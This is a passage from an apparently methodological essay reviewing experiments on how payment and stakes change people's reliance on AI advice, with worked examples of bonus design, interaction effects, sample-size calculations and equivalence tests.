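The last term disappears when θ = λ/P_H, which in the example above is a bonus of about 2.2p on top of the 6p reward. A bonus that is too large creates the opposite problem. If the reward is 3p and the bonus another 3p, the same participant earns 3.4p by solving alone, after deducting effort, but only 3p by accepting the answer of an AI that is never wrong.

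They tested the idea on 180 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or clicked through to a screen where they chose a category themselves. Humans were likely to outperform the AI on ten of the photographs, the AI was likely to do better on another ten, and the two were evenly matched on the rest. Everyone received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more under one of three schemes, with 60 people in each:

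- Baseline: 6p for each correct answer.
- Static bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the photograph alone.
- Dynamic bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p for solving alone, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

Participants accepted the AI's answer on 50.5% of photographs in the baseline group, 13.0% with the static bonus and 19.9% with the dynamic one. These averages give more weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted. A simple average of the reported rates for the three kinds of photograph gives 48%, 21% and 33%. The fall is still large, but the dynamic bonus had a more moderate effect than the weighted averages indicate.

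Accuracy barely differed between the groups, at 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the static bonus and 65.3% with the dynamic one. Holstein and colleagues report both differences from baseline as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In an ordinary comparison between groups of 60, differences that small could easily arise by chance, so the weighting seems to have made the test too sensitive. On the photographs where humans had the advantage, the dynamic bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. This result is more promising, but it would also fall short of significance in an ordinary test.

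The bonuses mainly reduced reliance on good advice. Where the AI was better, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the static bonus and 52.3% with the dynamic one. Where humans were better, it fell from an already low 22.1% to 15.4% and 13.1%, respectively. Measured by whether people clicked "accept", the bonuses reduced overreliance a little and increased underreliance a lot.

The clicks are misleading, though, because accuracy on the photographs where the AI was better went up slightly. Many participants chose to solve a photograph alone and then entered the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45.4% with the static bonus and 17.3% in the baseline group. Some of them will have reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they had done it to collect the bonus.

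The static bonus was probably also too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it so that accepting every answer and solving every photograph would pay the same, assuming that solving took 20 seconds. Participants in that group solved most of the photographs themselves and still averaged 27 in five minutes, or about 11 seconds each. At that speed, someone who solved everything and was right half the time would earn about 81p, while someone who accepted everything would earn 45p. A short pilot under the same time limit could have shown this.

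### One cent or fifty

The three schemes had the same maximum payout, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when the stakes rise. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had already tested that in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right, and ran five experiments in which participants tried to find which of a maze's four exits was correct, with help from a simulated AI.

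The experiment on payment had 114 participants and used large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half the participants saw only the exit the AI had chosen. The rest also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

People followed wrong advice less often when solving a maze correctly paid 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. The paper's text gives no percentages for this result, but if the scale is log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, someone who followed half of the wrong advice for 1 cent would follow about 28% of it for 50 cents.

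Highlighting the route had a larger effect (2.47 on the same scale) than multiplying the reward by 50. Highlighting makes checking much easier, because the participant only has to look for a place where the route crosses a wall. The other experiments also fit the effort explanation. People followed more wrong advice on medium mazes than on easy ones, and written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following them takes about as much work as solving the maze.

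The design may exaggerate the effect of the money. Participants experienced both rates of pay, and 50 cents probably feels like more to someone who has also worked for 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point. They measured only how often people followed wrong advice, so the result doesn't show whether the larger bonus also led people to reject correct advice.

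An accuracy bonus doesn't always have this effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not reduce overreliance among people rating an AI's output. Their unaided accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Effort and skill

Money can improve decisions only if trying harder helps. Almost anyone can solve a maze with enough patience, but patience may not help someone who doesn't know what a fake review looks like. This distinction is central to *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), which reviews 74 experiments that varied performance pay. The experiments predate modern AI advice, but many involved similar judgments and predictions.

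The most common finding was that higher pay did not change average performance, although it often made answers less variable, probably by reducing careless ones. When pay did make a difference, it was more often because experimenters had introduced a small payment than because they had increased an existing one. The review did not sample studies systematically, and it warned that some of the studies with no significant effect may have been too small to detect one.

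Camerer and Hogarth explain the pattern by treating a decision as a kind of production, with effort as the labour and the participant's knowledge and techniques as the capital. Pay can increase effort within minutes, but useful skills may take days or years to build. Extra pay therefore has little effect on performance in tasks that people already do well or lack the skills to do.

In a 1992 study by Libby and Lipe, people tried to remember 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Those paid for correct answers worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8. When people only had to recognise the checks on a list, the extra effort made little difference, with scores of 16.3 and 15.8.

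Another example resembles a modern experiment on AI advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Participants with no bonus mostly used the formula and were right 66% of the time. Those paid 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time. The bonus seems to have encouraged people to add their own judgment when doing so made their predictions worse. Camerer and Hogarth caution that studies in which pay made performance worse are likely to be controversial and need replication. Even so, a larger bonus may not bring reliance closer to the best level.

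Almost none of this early work used life-changing sums, so it left open whether people would answer better if much more depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of another kind for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, depending on the session. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

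The questions tested four well-known weaknesses in reasoning. One asked for the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when 1% of women screened have the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The answer is about 7.8%, but most people guess much higher. As with the warnings of delayed flights, the answer depends on how common the event is.

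Students spent about 40% longer on the questions when $130 was at stake than when $1.30 was, but their accuracy hardly improved. On questions like the mammogram one, stated in percentages, 11% of answers were about right for the smaller bonus and 8% for the larger, a difference that could be due to chance. Stating the problem in numbers of women instead raised the share to 25% for the smaller bonus, so clearer wording improved accuracy more than making the bonus a hundred times larger. The larger bonus clearly improved accuracy, by about ten percentage points, only on trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong but easy to check.

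The students were no more confident with the larger bonus, so they may have sensed that the extra time wasn't helping. A group of experts, made up of 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students, expected the money to have a larger effect. On average, they predicted that the small bonus would raise performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

The comparison between $1.30 and $130 is stronger than the one between unpaid and paid questions. Students were randomly assigned the sum they could win, whereas the unpaid questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. None of the questions involved AI advice. Enke and colleagues can rule out gains above about four percentage points on the abstract questions, but they can't rule out gains of up to 18 points on the more intuitive ones.

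These results are compatible with the maze experiment. Higher pay should reduce overreliance when participants could catch the AI's errors but don't bother to. When they lack the knowledge to catch the errors, higher pay will mostly make them slower. A designer therefore has to find out both how much effort a task takes and how much that effort improves the answers.

### Choosing a sum

A pilot can provide both numbers. The simplest estimate of effort cost is the extra time that careful work takes, multiplied by the hourly rate participants could earn elsewhere. If solving a case takes 20 seconds longer than copying the AI's answer, and participants typically earn £9 an hour, the effort costs about 5p. Kaur and colleagues recommend a higher base fee for harder tasks, and the same estimate can help set it.

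Time alone doesn't capture how unpleasant the work is. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured the value of easier work more directly in another experiment. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and an easier version with its explanation, for 50. If they chose the harder version, the offer for the easier one rose to 75, and if they chose the easier version, it fell to 25. After five such choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the participant had no preference. On medium mazes, people would give up about 19 more credits (about 2 cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions. They earned credits only for correct answers, so this difference includes the value of a better chance of being right. To measure effort alone, a pilot could make participants keep working on either version until they find the correct exit.

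The next step is to calculate what careless reliance would cost a participant. This requires the accuracy of someone who copies every answer, which is simply the AI's accuracy, and the accuracy of someone who checks each case carefully. The experimenter can estimate the second figure by randomly assigning some pilot participants to a version that makes them work through every case. Comparing people who chose to be careful with people who didn't would be misleading, because the careful ones may also be more skilled. The expected loss per case is then:

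(accuracy with care − accuracy of the AI) × (γ + β)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and careful participants are right 90% of the time. With a reward of 6p and no penalty, copying the AI loses a participant 0.6p per case on average and saves them effort worth 5p. The loss would equal the value of the effort if a right answer paid 50p more than a wrong one. Some participants will be slower than average or gain less from care, so a difference of £1 is safer.

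At £1 per correct answer, a careful participant would earn £18 over 20 cases. Adding a penalty can create the same stakes for less money. If each right answer earns 50p and each wrong one loses 50p, the difference between them is still £1, but a careful participant earns £8 on average and someone who copies the AI earns £6. The experimenter can promise that the total won't fall below zero, and with 20 cases hardly anyone who takes the task seriously will need that protection. Using fewer cases also saves money.

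For numerical estimates, the experimenter can put the typical error in weight and the typical distance to the advice into the flat-payoff formula and compare the result with the effort cost in the same way.

If careful participants are no more accurate than the AI, no accuracy bonus will make checking worthwhile. The experimenter could then choose cases where people can detect the AI's errors, or train participants first. If care does help, a second small pilot can compare the chosen sum with a token payment. If the chosen sum doesn't make people spend longer on the cases, it may still be too small, or they may not have noticed it or believed they would receive it. If they spend longer but make just as many mistakes, they probably lack the skill to do better, and the money would be better spent on training or clearer information than on a larger bonus.

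## Testing whether the stakes change the result

A pilot can show whether a larger payment makes people slower or more accurate, but not whether it would change the main study's conclusion. When the study estimates an average, such as how often people follow the AI, stakes matter if they shift that average. When it estimates a treatment effect, such as the benefit of adding an explanation, Fitzgerald's test is whether stakes change that effect.

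### The interaction between treatment and stakes

To find out, an experimenter can randomly assign participants to four groups, with or without the explanation and with or without real stakes. One equation describes the results:

Y = α + τD + δS + θDS

Y is the outcome, such as the percentage of correct answers. D is 1 for participants who get the explanation and 0 for the rest, and S is 1 with real stakes and 0 without. α is the average outcome with neither the explanation nor real stakes. τ is the effect of the explanation without stakes, and δ is the effect of stakes without the explanation. θ (which stood for a bonus in Holstein and colleagues' model) is now the interaction, the amount by which stakes change the effect of the explanation. With stakes, the explanation's effect is τ + θ.

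In this invented example, δ is zero and θ is not:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Real stakes | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

A researcher who compared paid and unpaid participants without showing them explanations would find 60% accuracy in both groups. They could reasonably conclude that stakes don't affect accuracy on this task. But if they then tested explanations only on unpaid participants, they would report a ten-point benefit that disappears when mistakes cost participants money.

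Averaging over all participants doesn't solve the problem. When half of them get the explanation, the average effect of stakes is δ + θ/2. If stakes raised accuracy from 60% to 65% without the explanation and lowered it from 70% to 65% with it, average accuracy would be 65% with or without stakes, even though the effect of the explanation had again fallen from ten points to zero. Stakes can also change the average without changing the effect of the explanation. If they raised accuracy by eight points in every group, an unpaid experiment would still have measured that effect correctly.

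The same reasoning applies to comparisons between existing groups. Fitzgerald criticises a 2025 study that compared risk-taking by doctors and students. The study used hypothetical choices, partly because earlier work had found no average difference between real and hypothetical ones. If real money affects doctors and students differently, the measured gap between them could still be wrong. A study that used hypothetical stakes to compare how much radiologists and students follow an AI would have the same weakness.

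### Studies that found no difference

In a call for papers on the subject, the journal Experimental Economics wrote that "recently there has been evidence that incentivization may not always matter". It gave the example of a 2022 meta-analysis by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, who found no systematic difference between real and hypothetical rewards in how strongly people prefer money now to money later. Other recent studies found no significant difference in the number of risky choices people make, or in their scores on trick questions like those Enke and colleagues used.

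All of these results concern levels, but researchers have applied them more widely. Fitzgerald found 46 articles that cited one or both of two such studies, and 15 of those articles did so to justify using data from purely hypothetical experiments. Levels also often change with the stakes. Camerer and Hogarth's review included 36 studies that compared hypothetical with real stakes, and in 26 of them the typical answer differed on at least one outcome.

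A test can also produce a null result because the real stakes are too small. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people to divide £1 between themselves and a stranger. People gave away similar amounts whether the pound was real or hypothetical. When another 308 people divided £5, those with real money kept more than those with hypothetical money. The £1 was probably too small to show this difference, but the first result alone might have suggested that real money doesn't matter.

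Some participants may not have known which condition they were in. In another experiment with 299 people, only about 30% of those who read that the payment was "hypothetical" understood that they would receive no real money. The instructions for an unpaid condition should therefore say that the money isn't real, and the experimenter should ask participants what they expect to earn.

Fitzgerald also re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else. Ceccato and colleagues (2018) had people divide five euros with a stranger, and described the choice as either giving money or taking it. Fang and colleagues (2021) offered people yogurt either in a virtual-reality shop or with ordinary photos and labels. In one part of the experiment by Enke and colleagues, students estimated quantities after considering an arbitrary number (an anchor), which tends to pull estimates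 towards it. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Experiment | Effect of hypothetical stakes on the average | Effect of hypothetical stakes on the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ceccato: share given away, "give" instead of "take" | +9.3 points | −9.5 points (−19.7 to +0.6) |
| Fang: chance of buying, virtual reality instead of photos or labels | +18 points | +5 points (−11 to +21) |
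| Enke: estimates from 0 to 100, per point of anchor | +6.0 | +0.02 (−0.13 to +0.16) |

The two measures clearly differ, and in the first experiment they have opposite signs. The signs are less informative than they seem, because they depend on which description counts as the treatment. If "take" were the treatment instead of "give", the −9.5 would become +9.5. In the third experiment, the tiny interaction is for a one-point difference in the anchor, as Fitzgerald acknowledges. For anchors 50 points apart, the interval runs from about −6 to +8, so the interaction could be as large as the average effect.

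None of the three interactions is statistically significant. The re-analyses are good evidence that a change in the average doesn't reliably predict a change in the treatment effect, but they don't show that stakes changed these effects.

Research on other topics has clearer examples of stakes changing the result. *Money Talks*, a conference poster by Fitzgerald, describes an experiment by Holt and Laury (2005) on whether people take fewer risks when payoffs are larger. The answer differed between real and hypothetical payoffs, although the average number of cautious choices did not differ significantly. In a 2024 study of vaccination by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, an incentive based on charitable donations made people less likely to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do it.

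Higher stakes don't always make people's choices more consistent with standard theory either. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) studied the Allais paradox, in which people switch between a safe and a risky gamble after a change that, according to the theory, shouldn't affect their choice. Raising the stakes made this inconsistency more common.

In the poster, Fitzgerald also predicts that hypothetical stakes will shrink the effects of treatments that work through money, such as a fine for errors, and inflate the effects of other treatments. If so, unpaid experiments would tend to exaggerate how much a label or an explanation changes reliance on AI. The prediction is a reasonable starting assumption, though the poster only proposes an experiment to test it.

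Comparing published studies that paid participants with others that didn't is cheaper than randomly assigning participants to real or hypothetical stakes, but it is a much weaker test. Economists, who usually pay, and psychologists, who often don't, also recruit different people and give different instructions. Only random assignment separates the effect of the money from these differences.

### AI advice and "I don't know"

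Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro used random assignment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a set of five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the football kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and used a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash.

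In the first experiment, Study 1a, 314 people answered questions with or without the option to ask the AI. Nothing depended on their answers. They declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed answers they had saved from the model earlier. People then declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

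Studies 2, 3 and 4 each had between 800 and 900 participants in four groups, with or without AI and with or without stakes. Participants with stakes gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Participants with AI could choose to see its answer in Studies 2 and 3, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. The table shows how often participants declined to answer.

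| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17.3% | 31.7% | 34.5% |
| No AI, stakes | 21.1% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| AI, no stakes | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| AI, stakes | 1.8% | 7.8% | 7.1% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that the AI would weaken this effect. In Study 3, stakes raised the rate of declining by 8.9 points without AI and by 6.2 points with it. The interaction was −2.8 points (after rounding), with a 95% interval from about −11 to +5. It wasn't significant in Studies 2, 3 or 4, and the researchers concluded that AI and stakes acted largely independently.

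The stakes were small, but large compared with the base fee of 30p. In Study 3, people with both AI and stakes got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong. Under the announced rule, they would lose an average of 36 cents over six questions, which they could have avoided by answering "I don't know" every time.

Participants probably didn't expect to lose by answering. Because the reward and penalty were equal, answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 2, participants with AI and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so by their own estimates they usually had reason to answer. Doubling both amounts wouldn't have changed the 50% threshold, though it might have persuaded some people to think harder about the AI's answer.

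### Percentages close to zero

The conclusion that AI and stakes acted independently holds when effects are measured in percentage points, but not when they are measured in odds in Studies 3 and 4. The odds of declining are the chance of declining divided by the chance of answering. Without stakes in Study 3, they were 0.317/0.683, or 0.46, for people without AI and 0.017/0.983, or 0.017, for people with it, a 27-fold gap. With stakes, the odds were 0.69 and 0.085, an 8-fold gap. In Study 4, the gap fell from 43-fold without stakes to 8-fold with them, while in Study 2 it stayed at about 15-fold.

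In Study 3, the AI lowered the rate of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points without stakes and 33 with them, but stakes made its effect much smaller when measured in odds. The two measures use the same four rates and differ because a rate can't fall below zero. Without stakes, people with no AI answered "I don't know" 31.7% of the time, so the AI could lower the rate by at most 31.7 points, and it came close to doing so. Stakes raised the starting rate to 40.7%, which left room for a larger fall. With stakes, the AI eliminated a smaller share of these answers (81%, compared with 95% without), but the fall in points was slightly larger.

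Percentage points are better for estimating how many extra answers an AI will get from people who would otherwise have declined. Odds are more useful for testing whether stakes counteract the AI's influence, since going from 1.7% to 7.8% is a large relative change even though it adds few answers. But the odds are sensitive to small changes in the rates. Each group in Study 3 had about 210 people, so 1.7% represents only about 21 answers. Rounding the four rates to whole percentages reduces the 27-fold gap to 23-fold.

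Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data and report the results on both scales if any rate is near 0% or 100%. They can also design the task to keep rates away from these limits. If the AI had been right on some questions, or had sometimes expressed doubt, people with access to it might have declined often enough to leave room for change in either direction.

### Accuracy and requests for advice

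In an exploratory analysis, Marcoccia and colleagues found that stakes did change the AI's effect on accuracy, the share of questions that people got right.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27.6% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| No AI, stakes | 33.4% | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| AI, no stakes | 10.0% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| AI, stakes | 17.3% | 16.0% | 14.3% |

In Studies 3 and 4, stakes made almost no difference to people without AI but raised accuracy by 5.5 and 7.2 points among people with it. The interactions, 6.3 and 7.2 points, are both significant. The harm from the AI appeared more than 1.5 times as large without stakes as with them. Because stakes changed accuracy almost only among people with AI, the interaction has the same direction whether it is measured in percentage points or odds.

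The low scores without stakes suggest that most people copied the AI. The scoring key accepted two of the AI's 18 saved answers (a green turtle and a white football kit), so copying them all would score up to 11%.

Stakes made people ask for advice less often. In Study 2, they requested it on 5.4 of the six questions without stakes and 4.9 with them. In Study 3, the figures were 5.3 and 4.5. Fewer requests can't explain the improvement in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice. People must have rejected more of it, either by thinking for themselves or by looking up the answer. The researchers didn't record whether participants used other sources, and they found that newer commercial models answered most of the questions correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from consulting a better AI.

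The effect of stakes also depends on which outcome is measured. A wrong answer and "I don't know" lower the share of right answers equally, although in many jobs a wrong answer is much worse. In Study 3, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 points without stakes and 44 points with them. A version of the experiment with only hypothetical stakes would have overstated the loss of right answers but estimated the increase in wrong ones almost correctly. Because the AI was almost always wrong, none of the studies can show whether stakes would also have led people to reject good advice.

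### Reminders and other changes

In Study 2, participants read the payment rule only once, at the start, and stakes had no significant effect on how often they declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten the rule or hadn't taken much notice of it. In Study 3, the researchers repeated the rule with every question, and the effect became significant both with and without AI.

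However, in Study 3 they also stopped asking people to rate their confidence after every answer. Those ratings might have encouraged people to guess in Study 2. Among people with neither AI nor stakes, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 17% in Study 2 to 32% in Study 3. Reminders can't have caused that rise, because this group had no payment rule to be reminded of. Dropping the ratings may have, though the two studies also recruited different people.

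The evidence for reminders is also weaker than the change from "not significant" to "significant" implies. Without AI, the effect of stakes was 3.8 points in Study 2 and 8.9 in Study 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI, the effect rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Reminders cost nothing and make the stakes harder to overlook, so they are worth including. To find out what they do, an experimenter would have to randomly assign them within one study and keep everything else the same.

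Experimenters who introduce feedback together with a bonus have a similar problem, because they can't tell which of the two changed people's behaviour. The comparison also depends on what the unpaid group is told, since "no stakes" can mean either an imaginary bonus or no mention of one. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, found that people worked slightly harder for imaginary payments than when nobody mentioned such payments, but much less hard than for real ones.

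### How many participants an interaction needs

An interaction takes far more participants to measure than the treatment effect itself. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across people, an effect estimated from n people in two equal groups has a standard error (a measure of its likely chance error) of

2σ/√n

An interaction is a difference between two effects. Estimated from m people in four equal groups, it has a standard error of

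4σ/√m

With the same number of people, an interaction's standard error is twice that of a simple treatment effect. The interaction is often smaller as well. If it is half the size of the treatment effect, detecting it as reliably means cutting its standard error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people.

For example, suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 10 points and σ is 20 points, about the same as in the film experiments. An ordinary two-group study needs about 126 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A study testing whether stakes change the effect needs about 2,000 people if stakes cut it in half, and about 500 if they eliminate it.

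An earlier version of Fitzgerald's paper gives a multiple of eight instead of 16, citing Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich. The two figures are consistent if the eight refers to a four-group study in which the researcher estimates the treatment effect using only the half of the participants in one stakes condition.

Standard labels for effect sizes can hide the fact that a sample is too small. Marcoccia and colleagues calculated that 648 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting a "small" interaction, and they recruited more than that. But given how much people varied in Study 3, a "small" interaction comes to about 17 percentage points. The effect of stakes without AI was only 9 points, so even if the AI had completely cancelled it, the interaction would have been about half the size they had planned for. They would have needed about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point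 interaction, and about 5,900 for one half that size. Researchers should decide what size of interaction they care about, in percentage points or whatever unit they will report, before they calculate the sample size.

### Showing that stakes make no difference

An interaction can be non-significant because stakes don't matter or because the study was too small to tell. An equivalence test can distinguish between these explanations. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a margin, the largest interaction that would be too small to matter. If the 90% interval for the interaction lies entirely between the negative and positive margins, the researcher can claim that any interaction is negligible. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a large positive interaction and the other a large negative one.

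The researcher should base the margin on the decision the study is meant to inform. If an explanation adds 10 points of accuracy and would still be worth having with a gain of only 5, then 5 points is a sensible margin. With σ again at 20 points and no true interaction, the researcher would need about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of passing the test.

The film experiments would fail an equivalence test. The 90% interval for the accuracy interaction in Study 2 runs from about −3 to +6 points. For "I don't know" answers in Study 3, it runs from about −10 to +4, and a margin wide enough to contain that interval would be larger than the entire effect of stakes without AI. Both results are best described as inconclusive, and the intervals show how much uncertainty remains. Fitzgerald finds that researchers comparing hypothetical and real stakes often treat a non-significant difference as a negligible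 one. One exception is a 2021 study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, who used equivalence tests to show that paying people barely changed how many safe options they chose, though that result concerns the level of a behavior rather than whether stakes change the effect of something else.

Few reliance studies can afford the thousands of participants needed to test whether stakes change the result, and many don't need that test. A researcher who wants to know how an explanation works when mistakes have real consequences can give everyone real stakes and compare two groups, which needs only a sample of the usual size. Fitzgerald favours this approach because a finding that stakes don't change the effect of one treatment is little evidence that they won't change the effect of another. To save money, he suggests paying only a randomly chosen share of participants and telling everyone so in advance.

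Paying a random subset of participants works only if the chance of payment still feels worthwhile. When Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave people a one-in-ten chance that their division of £5 would be real, they behaved much like people whose money was hypothetical. An average of 50p was apparently too little to change their behaviour. An experimenter who pays one participant in ten should therefore weigh a tenth of the bonus, not the full amount, against the effort the task takes.

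## What happened when experimenters changed the pay

Several researchers have given people a decision aid or AI advice and varied what they earned for being right. Pay made people use the aid less in some of these experiments and more in others, and sometimes it mainly changed which advice they followed. The tasks and payment rules differ so much that these results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they don't support a general claim that higher stakes either increase or reduce people's reliance on AI.

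### Paid participants who overrode a good rule

The best-known example of pay reducing the use of a helpful aid comes from *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986). Participants saw three grades for each of 20 students and predicted who had received honours. The aid was a rule to predict honours for anyone with at least two As, which was right 70% of the time. Participants were right 66% of the time without a bonus and 63% of the time when paid 10 cents per correct prediction.

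The bonus probably changed fewer decisions than descriptions of the experiment suggest. If the rule was equally reliable for every student, overriding it cut the chance of a correct prediction from 70% to 30%. In that case, given their scores, unpaid participants would have overridden the rule for about two of the 20 students, and paid participants for three or four. Both groups may have overridden it more often if they mostly did so in borderline cases, where it was less reliable. Paid participants earned about 14 cents less in total than if they had always followed the rule.

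The participants also had no way to predict better than the rule. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) point out in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* that Arkes and colleagues simulated the data so that any information outside the rule was random. An admissions officer, by contrast, may know something relevant that a formula leaves out, such as an applicant's long illness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bonus can encourage people to override a rule, but not that a professional's overrides will make predictions worse.

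Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, got the same result when people predicted bond ratings, the grades agencies give to debt. Camerer and Hogarth connect both experiments to many studies in which experts in law, medicine and psychiatry predict less accurately than simple formulas. Camerer and Hogarth attribute the harmful effect of pay to extra effort, but Arkes and colleagues didn't measure effort directly, so this is only one possible explanation of their result.

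### Paid participants who used the algorithm more

More recent experiments have found the opposite. Neumann and colleagues gave people real data and a decision rule for predicting others' performance, and paid some of them for accuracy. They expected pay to reduce use of the rule among people who hadn't learned why such rules work, but pay slightly increased its use overall.

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024; published in Management Science, January 2026) reports the largest experiment. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices with help from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for better estimates, and others competed in a tournament. The last two groups spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than the group with fixed pay.

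An earlier summary of the experiment, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts this result with those of Arkes and Ashton. It also reports that incentives improved participants' estimates both with and without the algorithm's advice, so greater reliance on the algorithm can't be the only reason paid participants did better.

The tournament and individual performance pay had similar effects. This is a little surprising, because a tournament can reward people for departing from advice that their rivals follow. Participants either didn't notice this opportunity or didn't think it was worth taking.

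In an experiment this large, a statistically clear effect can still be small. If the three pay schemes had equal numbers of participants, a comparison between two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. So the experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its practical importance.

Greiner and colleagues also told some participants that the algorithm incorporated human expertise. This description made people use the advice more, especially when their pay was fixed. A study with only fixed pay would therefore have overestimated the description's effect on people paid for accuracy. This is consistent with Fitzgerald's prediction about unpaid experiments, since the description is a treatment that doesn't work through money.

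### Pay combined with feedback

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, or adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions wrongly.

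In their third experiment, 450 people recruited on Prolific were split into two groups. One group earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The other group got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot. (The paper reports 238 people in the bonus group and 212 in the other, but its overall averages are consistent only if those two numbers are swapped.) The table shows the share of correct answers.

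| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% | +12.5 points |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% | +14.8 points |
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% | +21.8 points |

People with pay and feedback were also more selective about the chatbot's advice. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. When it was right, they followed it 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%. These rates cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and the pay or feedback may have changed when they did so. The accuracy figures in the table include everyone, so they don't have this problem.

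Even with pay and feedback, participants accepted most of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the chatbot. Their accuracy also still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. It was 35.5 points higher on questions where the chatbot was right than on questions where it was wrong, compared with 37.8 points higher without pay and feedback.

The rise from 30.7% to 45.5% may not reflect greater resistance to bad advice, because people in the paid group were also much better at answering questions alone. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points in the unpaid group and 18.7 in the paid group. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the difference between these drops could easily be due to chance. Pay and feedback left people better off overall, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm done by a wrong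 chatbot.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Someone who copies the chatbot and then sees that the answer was wrong has learned that it makes mistakes, and may check it next time without being paid to. Feedback could also have alerted people that the questions were tricky. Camerer and Hogarth expect pay and feedback to strengthen each other. If so, their combined effect would be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Separating them would take an experiment with four groups that received pay, feedback, both or neither.

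According to Neumann and colleagues, telling people the outcomes of uncertain predictions makes their judgments less consistent and therefore less accurate. A rule that is right 70% of the time will fail for three students in ten, and a person who changes strategy after each failure will do worse than one who sticks with the rule. On a reasoning question, though, a wrong answer is a good reason to think again. Researchers studying pay should therefore either withhold feedback or give it to everyone.

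### Penalties for wrong answers

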